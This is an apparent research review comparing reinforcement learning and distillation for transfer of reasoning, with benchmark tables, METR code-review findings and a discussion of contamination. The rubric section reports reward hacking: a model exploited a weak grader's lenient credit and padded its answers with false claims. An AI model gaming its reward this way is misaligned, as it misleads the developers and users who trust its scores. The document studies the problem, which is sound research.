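| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

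The two models were within four points of each other on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, but almost 19 points apart on LiveCodeBench. Some of the SFT student's gains transferred to science and planning, where it improved a lot, but it got worse at programming and on all four non-reasoning tests.

We can calculate an index by dividing a model's average relative gain on the non-reasoning tests by its average relative gain in maths and multiplying by 100. The reinforcement learning model's relative gains on the non-reasoning tests are 182% on CoQA, 9% on MC-TACO, 1% on IFEval and 14% on HaluEval, an average of 51.6%. Its average relative gain in maths is 175.9%, so its index is 29.3. The SFT student's index is −41.2.

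Relative gains give a lot of weight to tests on which the base model did badly. CoQA, where the base model scored 10, supplies nearly 90% of the relative gain behind the 29.3, and without it the index would be about 5. The index for other reasoning tasks is even less robust. Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for SFT, but their scores imply about 84 and 86, putting SFT slightly ahead. Nearly all of that comes from ACPBench, without which the values are about 15 for reinforcement learning and −0.5 for SFT. The raw scores are more informative than the index and support the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning did much better than SFT on programming and the non-reasoning tests, and about the same on science and planning.

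### Repeating the comparison on two base models

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which unlike the Qwen model had already received instruction training. They used about 48,000 of the same maths problems for reinforcement learning and 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B for SFT. They then tested each model on four maths benchmarks and 14 others, some of which appear below. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and ToolUse tests whether a model calls a software tool correctly.

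| Test | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 11.9 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
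| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning again did less harm than SFT, but its gains in maths did not reliably transfer to other tasks. Outside maths, it raised Qwen's score on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma's on only four. SFT raised Qwen's score on four and Gemma's on none. Gemma also gained little in maths from reinforcement learning, so it had less to transfer.

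The Qwen SFT student scored 63.0 on AIME 2024, almost twice the reinforcement learning model's score, and did nearly nine points better at science. But it became much worse at programming than it was before training, so the maths and science scores alone would mislead a developer choosing between the two models.

Some of these losses may not reflect a loss of ability. HaluEval requires a "yes" or "no" answer, so random guessing should score roughly 50%, yet both SFT students scored 0.0, probably because their answers weren't in the required format. On ToolUse, Cheng and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and a student that has learned to write long traces could reach that limit before making the tool call. The reinforcement learning model made a related mistake on one ToolUse question. It wrote the correct call, then invented further steps of the interaction and repeated the call,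 which made its response wrong. The test set-up also affects measured gains. The same Qwen base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in Huan and colleagues' evaluation and 54.3 in Cheng and colleagues', so most of the large improvement in the earlier experiment may have been in answer format.

Cheng and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting results with a theory about strategies. In their model, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem, such as algebra or an exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes the odds between two strategies, and some of that change carries over to other problems:

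new odds on another problem = old odds × (factor by which training changed the odds)^c

Here c measures how similarly the model represents the two problems, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Suppose maths training moves the odds of algebra over search from 1:1 to 9:1. On a new problem with c = 0.5 that also started at 1:1, the odds become 3:1, because the square root of 9 is 3. The model now tries a search 25% of the time instead of 50%. This helps if algebra solves the new problem, but halves the model's chances if only a search does.

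In this theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems and preserves their relative probabilities in the base model. SFT strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, so its results depend more on how well the teacher and student match. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is why Gemma lost more than Qwen when imitating a Qwen teacher.

Another language model classified the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base Qwen model to 2.66 after reinforcement learning, as expected from the theory. The theory is compatible with gains on some tasks and losses on others, but it can't be used to predict which tasks will gain, because nobody can measure c or list a model's strategies beforehand.

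### Training on puzzles and games

Training on puzzles gives a cleaner test of transfer than training on maths, because a puzzle set can entirely leave out the subject matter being tested. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, and the puzzle set had 36 other types of puzzle. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

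| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model trained on logic improved by 24 points in maths but by only 3 on other kinds of puzzle. If it had learned a general skill in logical deduction, we would expect it to improve at least as much on the puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the base model had seen a lot of maths in pre-training, and that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out this ability. Some of the improvement may come merely from learning to finish with a usable answer. The base model scored about 10% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to do this. Learning to do so would raise its score whatever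 subject it trained on.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on games with training on ordinary reasoning data, using copies of the same 4-billion-parameter base model. A language model wrote new two-player games, and a second model independently implemented the rules of each game as a check. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, then played against itself, and the student learned from its reasoning and moves by supervised fine-tuning. The student's average over 13 benchmarks in maths, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning rose from 45.5 to 62.5. A student trained on the same amount of the teacher's non-game reasoning reached 60.8, so about 15 of the 17 points didn't depend on games, and games added only 1.7. Surprisingly, game play worked as well as ordinary reasoning data, which suggests that the student was mainly learning how to reason at length.

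In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one on 100 games shown as grids of text symbols, including versions of Snake and simple dungeon games, one on 100 maths problems, and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested these models and the base model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, the base model solved 56.0%, the code-trained model 59.0%, the maths-trained model 62.3% and the game-trained model 63.5%.

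The game-trained model's lead over the maths-trained model is small, and it reversed when the limit was 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The games also produced new situations throughout training, while the maths run repeated the same 100 problems, so the lead may come from variety rather than from games. Much of the improvement over the base model could come from finishing within the token limit, which is useful to users, rather than from better reasoning. The base model hit the limit on 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained model did so on 6.5%.

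The game-trained model gained seven points on short generated problems but showed no detectable gain on tests less like the games. Its average on recent maths competitions was 78.6% before training and 78.4% after. On tests of fixing real software, its score went from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 8.0% to 8.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. None of these changes is statistically clear.

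The largest gains from puzzles to maths come from an experiment with a student that initially did very little reasoning. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on four kinds of grid puzzle and no maths problems. They used SFT on a DeepSeek model's correct solutions, then reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 9.4% to 27.0% after SFT and to 29.6% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from training on the teacher's traces. On the much harder OlymMATH-Hard, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

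Here SFT on a teacher's text transferred well, unlike in the maths experiments. One reason may be that the student had little style of its own to lose. Its solutions to OlymMATH problems averaged 2.8 identifiable steps before training and 19.6 afterwards, including checks and abandoned attempts that it had almost never written before.

In these experiments, a habit of longer, more complete working is most of what transfers beyond the puzzle's own format. Skill at the puzzle itself transfers much less. The habit helps most on maths that the base model was already close to solving.

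### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

If training on puzzles mainly draws out existing maths ability, the same might be true of RLVR in general. Researchers have tried to settle this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem but a pass@1024 of almost 100%. Pass@1 is meant to measure reliability, while pass@k with a large k is meant to measure which problems the model can solve at all.

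Yue and colleagues started the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but that the base model solved more problems when given enough attempts. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 triples from about 15% to 45%, but pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

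Cheng and colleagues found both this pattern and its opposite. The table compares their Qwen base model with the version trained with reinforcement learning on maths. BoxNet is one of the Reasoning Gym tasks.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | Trained, pass@1 | Base, pass@1024 | Trained, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
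| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

With so many attempts, lucky guesses become a serious problem. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time, so the base model's 100% on GPQA-Diamond is not evidence that it knows science. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Guessing also favours the base model, because training tends to make a model's answers less varied. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, and on CodeContests the two models were almost level.

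The AIME results also depend on very few responses. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems that the trained model never solved. In 1,024 attempts, the base model solved one of them three times and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 comes from two problems that the base model never solved. The trained model solved one of them 24 times and the other once. Neither change is statistically significant.

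One reply to Yue and colleagues is therefore to check the working as well as the answer. Wen and colleagues did this in 2026, and according to Cheng and colleagues it can change which model comes out ahead. In Zhang's *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems, and about 34% of the solutions with correct answers failed automatic checks of their steps. The checks were crude because they looked for patterns in the text, and they would have rejected some sound solutions. But the problems were easy, and on hard ones a larger share of a base model's rare successes may be luck.

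Another reply is that the training was too short, or the tasks too familiar. Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve, mostly where the base model had done badly. The BoxNet result is consistent with this, and adding code problems to the training raised pass@1024 on BoxNet to 67%. Maniparambil and colleagues similarly claim that their puzzle training led to a higher "capability ceiling". Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard rose from 16% to 23% after SFT, then to 36% after a version of reinforcement learning that also rewarded unusual correct solutions. However, 32 attempts are too few to find a ceiling. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has only a 15% chance of solving it within 32, so raising that rate to one in 20 would look like a new ability.

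Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a strategy is new to the trained model. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time.

No value of k can fully settle the question, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. Even a problem that the base model fails 1,024 times in a row could have a true success rate of nearly 0.3%. The experiments support the more modest claim that ordinary RLVR runs mostly make models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Signs that RLVR lets models solve new problems are clearer on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. Cui and colleagues found much the same when they looked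 for newly solvable problems after on-policy distillation.

The distinction matters more to a developer choosing a training method than to a user. An ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt, and most realistic tasks have no such check. The distinction matters to a developer because RLVR can reward only what the model already writes, while a teacher's text can contain solutions that the student would almost never produce. Maniparambil and colleagues used SFT first because their base model solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. After SFT, the model solved 22% to 45% of the puzzles, depending on the kind.

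### When transfer has occurred

Variety in the training tasks has the most direct support among the conditions that researchers associate with transfer. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a student averaged 62.5 after training on 29 families of games and 60.6 after training on three, with the same number of training tokens. In *Stratagem* (2026), which also used self-play, training on several games gave the best results on six of nine benchmarks. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's maths training, its AIME 2024 score rose from 33.1 to 46.2 and its planning score from 66.1 to 72.1, though its ToolUse and IFEval scores fell a little further. Yang and colleagues found that the order of training matters too. A model trained on science and then on maths dropped from 38.3% to 25.4% on the science test, while one trained on maths, science and logic together reached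 40.0%.

Researchers have also varied the base model, but not in a way that isolates the effect of its ability. Qwen and Gemma responded very differently to the same maths problems, but they differ in pre-training data and instruction training as well as in skill. Results for model size are mixed. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, the other-reasoning index rose from −25 to 13 between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the SFT model S1.1, but fell from 25 to 16 between the same sizes of OpenThinker2. Yang and colleagues suggest that maths benefits from all kinds of training because the base model had already seen so much of it. This is plausible but untested, and testing it would require base models that differ only in how much maths they saw.

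The case for limiting drift, or how far training moves a model's predictions from where they started, rests on measurements, not experiments that vary drift. On IFEval prompts, Huan and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the base model of 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT on the teacher's short answers. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT student filled its response with words like "Hmm" and "Wait". But another of their measures, based on the model's internal activations, supports the case less well. It shows almost the same drift on non-reasoning tasks for reinforcement learning (36.9) as for SFT on long traces (38.2), although the reinforcement learning model improved on those tasks and the SFT model got much worse. Both teams also trained their SFT students at the same learning rate, and Lin and colleagues' work suggests that a lower one would have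 avoided some of the losses. Low drift probably protects what a model can already do more than it causes transfer, since an unchanged model would have no drift but also no gains.

The most intuitive explanation for transfer is that tasks share sub-skills, but this is also one of the hardest to test. Maniparambil and colleagues classified the steps in their model's solutions and found that ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles cut tentative hypotheses by 70% and backtracks by 80%. Adding a reward for unusual solutions restored much of this behaviour, and pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard was 36% instead of 29%. This suggests that shared sub-skills contribute to transfer, but the reward could have helped in other ways. On the 16 problems that only the model trained with this reward solved, the sequences of steps they associate with recovering from a mistake appeared in 11 of 512 attempts, including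 three of the 24 successful ones. They describe the analysis as a diagnostic, not a causal proof.

Zhang's experiment comes closer to changing a sub-skill directly, although it only tests transfer from easy maths to harder maths. The model started at 45.5% on MATH-500. After five rounds of training on its own solutions to grade-school problems, it scored 51.2% if Zhang kept only solutions whose steps passed the checks, and 46.2% if he kept every solution with a correct answer. Training on better working seems to have helped with harder problems, while selecting for correct answers alone did not. But each answer was limited to 2,048 tokens, so the filtered training may just have taught the model to be brief. A stronger test would be to remove all checking and backtracking from a teacher's puzzle traces, keep their length the same, and see whether the gain in maths disappears.

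## What an automatic check leaves out

Even when maths training carries over to science or planning, the new tasks still have checkable answers. Much of what people want from a piece of work can't be checked against an answer. In RLVR, two responses that pass the check get the same reward, even if one is clear and the other muddled. The tests for a code change run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They don't check whether a colleague could read the code, whether the documentation is adequate, whether the change fits the project's conventions, or whether it meets requirements that nobody wrote down.

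### One code change, judged twice

In 2025, METR published a worked example using a task from stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string by counting visible characters. This is tricky because a computer stores some emoji, such as a family, as several characters joined together. The person who wrote the original function had written 26 test cases for ten kinds of input, including empty strings, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote a version that passed the tests.

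METR's reviewer then compared the two versions and found that they did the same thing. But Claude's was longer, had its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for that, and checked inputs redundantly. The change also lacked adequate documentation, formatting and tests of its own. The reviewer estimated that it needed another 15 minutes of work before the project could accept it, although RLVR with the automatic tests would have given it full reward.

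Another task in the same set was to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The instructions left unstated whether the function should also return the list, and the tests didn't check this. Claude's version returned it, while the human's returned nothing.

Tests can also check for things the task doesn't require. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a problem whose tests require a function with a particular name, although a correct fix doesn't need one. Many valid solutions therefore fail, and a model rewarded for passing such tests would learn to guess names.

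### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The string function was one of 18 tasks that METR took from stdlib-js and a second project, Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of Claude's changes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. The table shows how many had each kind of problem.

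| Problem | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests tended to have a working core function, but passing was a weak indicator of the other four qualities. Four changes are far too few to estimate these rates, though, and both projects have unusually high standards. The reviewers estimated that each of the four changes would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original work took.

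In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

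Since maintainers often rejected even good changes, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the models' average pass rate on the tests and their acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

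The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the reported problem. The last two are functional errors, so the tests had also missed some mistakes of the kind they were supposed to catch. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The test results therefore showed more progress between the two models than the maintainers' decisions did.

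METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. However, each model had a single attempt and no feedback, which put it at a disadvantage because human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

Acceptance by a maintainer isn't a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents for software that ran too slowly. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked.

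### Equal maths scores, unequal answers to open questions

Code review shows what test scores leave out. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of using an automatic check as the training reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the choice of prompts and the reward.

The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from the web with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering, and chat requests without reference answers, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between responses. The reward model scores the whole response without using a reference answer.

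Yin and colleagues tested the resulting models on maths, science, programming and two collections of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For both collections, a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model, which is GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval 2 and an early version of GPT-4 for Arena-Hard. The table shows the five runs that used a single source of prompts. The last two columns give the percentage of these comparisons won.

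| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

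The five trained models are within about two points of one another on MATH-500 but up to 31 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. A developer who chose the model with the best maths score would get the one that scored worst on both open-ended tests.

The choice of prompts and reward mattered much more for open-ended requests than for maths, where neither had much effect. Switching from the answer check to the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with maths prompts, but 12.7 with web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model can help only if the prompts allow responses to differ in more than the final answer. Broader prompts helped little without the reward model. Even General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers trained with an answer check on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3. The table omits only the combination of chat prompts with an answer check, because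 chat prompts have no answers to check against.

Judges often favour long and heavily formatted answers, and the chat-trained model did write more. Its typical AlpacaEval answer was 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the models trained with an answer check. The AlpacaEval scores already include a statistical correction for length. Arena-Hard's optional correction for length and formatting reduced the chat-trained model's lead over the maths-trained one only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

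The choice of judge made more difference. Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge for the scores in the table. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, the order stayed the same, but the lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31 points to 13. Reward models and judge models are both trained on human preferences, so they may share biases, such as favoring a confident tone, that neither correction removes. The chat-trained model is probably better at open-ended requests, but it is unclear by how much.

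Training with answer checks on maths alone also improved open-ended answers, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Part of the reason may be that the base model often failed to stop. A quarter of its Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with 3% after maths training. The experiment covers single answers to single requests, without tools or long projects, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a maintainer's review.

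### What a filter passes on to a student

None of these five models learned from a teacher. In RLVR, any quality that the check doesn't test comes from the model's own tendencies, but in distillation by SFT, the student learns it from the teacher's responses. When a response is a code change, for example, the student learns from the comments and documentation as well as from the parts that the tests check.

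Developers often have a teacher write many answers and keep only those that pass a check. What this does to an untested quality depends on how that quality relates to passing:

share of kept answers with the quality = share of all answers with it × (pass rate of answers with it / overall pass rate)

Suppose a teacher properly documents 40% of its code changes, and its changes pass the tests 60% of the time with or without proper documentation. If a filter keeps only the changes that pass, 40% of those will still be properly documented. If documented changes pass 70% of the time and the others 50%, the share rises only to about 48%. A filter of this kind leaves a teacher's good and bad habits in much the same proportions as before, whether the teacher is careful or careless.

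*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a student can learn useful habits from its teacher. The experiment compared two versions of a 36-billion-parameter model, one with 500 of Claude Opus 4's attempts at fixing software added to its SFT data. The version trained on Claude's attempts fixed 48% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28% for the other. It also wrote tests in 94% of its attempts, up from 75%, and a script to reproduce the bug in 19%, up from 3%, though the benchmark requires neither. Judging how close the student came to its teacher would also require Claude's own rates.

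Unwanted traits can also pass from teacher to student, and filtering may not stop them. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) recounts, Cloud and colleagues found that a student could pick up a teacher's trait from number sequences, code or reasoning traces unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated this with code from a teacher with a fondness for cats. The student picked up the trait even after one filter removed every sample containing the word "cat" and a second model screened the rest for subtler references. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on training the student with LoRA. A liking for cats is also very different from careless engineering, so these experiments show only that screening answers one at a time can miss something a student will learn.

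What a check omits leads to a gap between student and teacher only when the student is worse at the untested qualities. If both write equally poor documentation, both lose the same marks in a broader evaluation. Suppose instead that each passes a benchmark's tests on 60% of tasks, but maintainers would accept half of the teacher's passing changes and a quarter of the student's. The teacher then produces usable work on 30% of tasks and the student on 15%, despite their equal benchmark scores.

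Which of these qualities a student would lose is mostly conjecture. Documentation and formatting have a visible pattern that repeats in every example, and the students in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments easily learned ChatGPT's layout and tone. Fit with a project is probably harder to learn, because the right choice varies by project and depends on reading a lot of existing code. If so, a student's changes might look as tidy as its teacher's but more often duplicate a function the project already has.

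Direct comparisons of students and teachers on such qualities are scarce. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) comes fairly close by comparing the working habits of ten coding agents on SWE-bench. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a student of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale recorded the sequence of actions in each attempt, such as searching, reading, editing and testing, and measured how much the agents' patterns differed on a scale from 0 to 1. The student and its teacher differed by 0.25, about half as much as other pairs. Both were also unusually likely to create a file and then immediately run a test. But the study measures the kinds of action an agent takes, not how well it writes code, and it covers only one student and teacher.

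Outside coding, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, warn that a student may match its teacher's accuracy but differ in truthfulness and ethical judgement, partly because the training text contains few examples of either. Their experiments focus on repairing such faults in students of 1.2 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the models people use for real work.

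METR's method would suit a more direct experiment. Maintainers could review code changes from a student and its teacher without knowing which model wrote each one, using only tasks where both had passed the tests. Any difference in acceptance would then come from something the tests did not check.

### Rubrics and learned reward models

Developers can also use checks that don't require a single right answer, such as Yin and colleagues' reward model. A model trained first on maths with an answer check and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH-500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than any run in the table.

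Another option is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A grader model checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the response meets the first and third criteria, it scores 0.7. A rubric can reward documentation or clear reasoning as easily as a correct result. For code changes, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) finds that automatically generated rubrics can expose faults that tests miss, although some criteria are redundant or too specific.

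Huang and colleagues used a rubric to improve how a model works on a bug. Its four criteria were following a sensible workflow, gathering useful information, planning, and avoiding careless errors. They started with a version of their model that fixed 28% of bugs. Training it on 500 of its own attempts that had passed the tests raised the figure to 36.6%. They then collected 500 different attempts that also passed the tests, but in which a grader had chosen the best of several possible actions at every turn. Training on these raised the figure to 42.6%, and the model made avoidable errors, such as trying to open a file that didn't exist, in 28% of its attempts instead of 33%.

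The rubric therefore improved the test results as well as the habits. Some of the gain may have come from the grader's access to the correct fix, since it could steer the model towards the right files. The 42.6% is also the best result from four variants, and the lowest was 39.3%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the version that had learned from Claude Opus 4, the rubric gave 50.6% and the tests alone 46.8%. With 500 bugs in the benchmark, sampling error could account for much of that difference.

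Reinforcement learning can exploit a grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. They compared the grader's decisions with those of three leading models from different companies. They then counted the criteria that the grader newly marked as met but all three models rejected.

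With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the three models' assessment levelled off. The weak grader often gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic.

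A better grader cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same three models as judges to compare a model's answers before and after it was trained on medical questions with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

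The weighting of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% to things it should avoid, such as errors. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one includes. With these weights, a model can gain reward by adding material, and the trained models' answers did become longer and contain more false claims. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different weights would prevent the decline. Their judges are language models too, though they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

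Learned reward models have a similar weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training against a reward model eventually lowered the score from a more reliable one. Several remedies for rubrics appeared in 2026. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in a rubric before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so the model never trains twice on the same rubric. Neither method adds a criterion that nobody thought to include.

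A developer could use such a grader more cautiously, as a second filter on the teacher's answers after the tests. Because the teacher wasn't trained against the grader, learning from its filtered answers would give the student less opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers would still favour padded ones if the rubric rewarded length. The filter also can't add a quality that none of the teacher's answers has.

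## How a benchmark score can overstate what was learned

A student can match its teacher's benchmark score without matching the teacher's ability, even on the kind of task the benchmark covers. The student may have trained on the test problems or close imitations of them, or its developer may have picked it from many versions because it happened to score well. Each of these raises the score by more than it raises the capability. The test may also be too easy to separate the two models.

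### Test problems in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer that it would otherwise have to work out. Most benchmarks are public, so copies spread across websites and code repositories, and a developer who trains on trillions of tokens can collect some by accident. Distillation can also cause contamination. Developers often ask a teacher to write new problems in the style of a benchmark, and a teacher that has memorised the benchmark may reproduce the real ones, which a filter for correct answers would keep.

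One way to detect contamination is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, has been public since 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from any language model, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. They matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

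Some models still did up to 8% worse on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, as you would expect if they had memorised some of it. But the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a model good enough to solve such problems gains little from having seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

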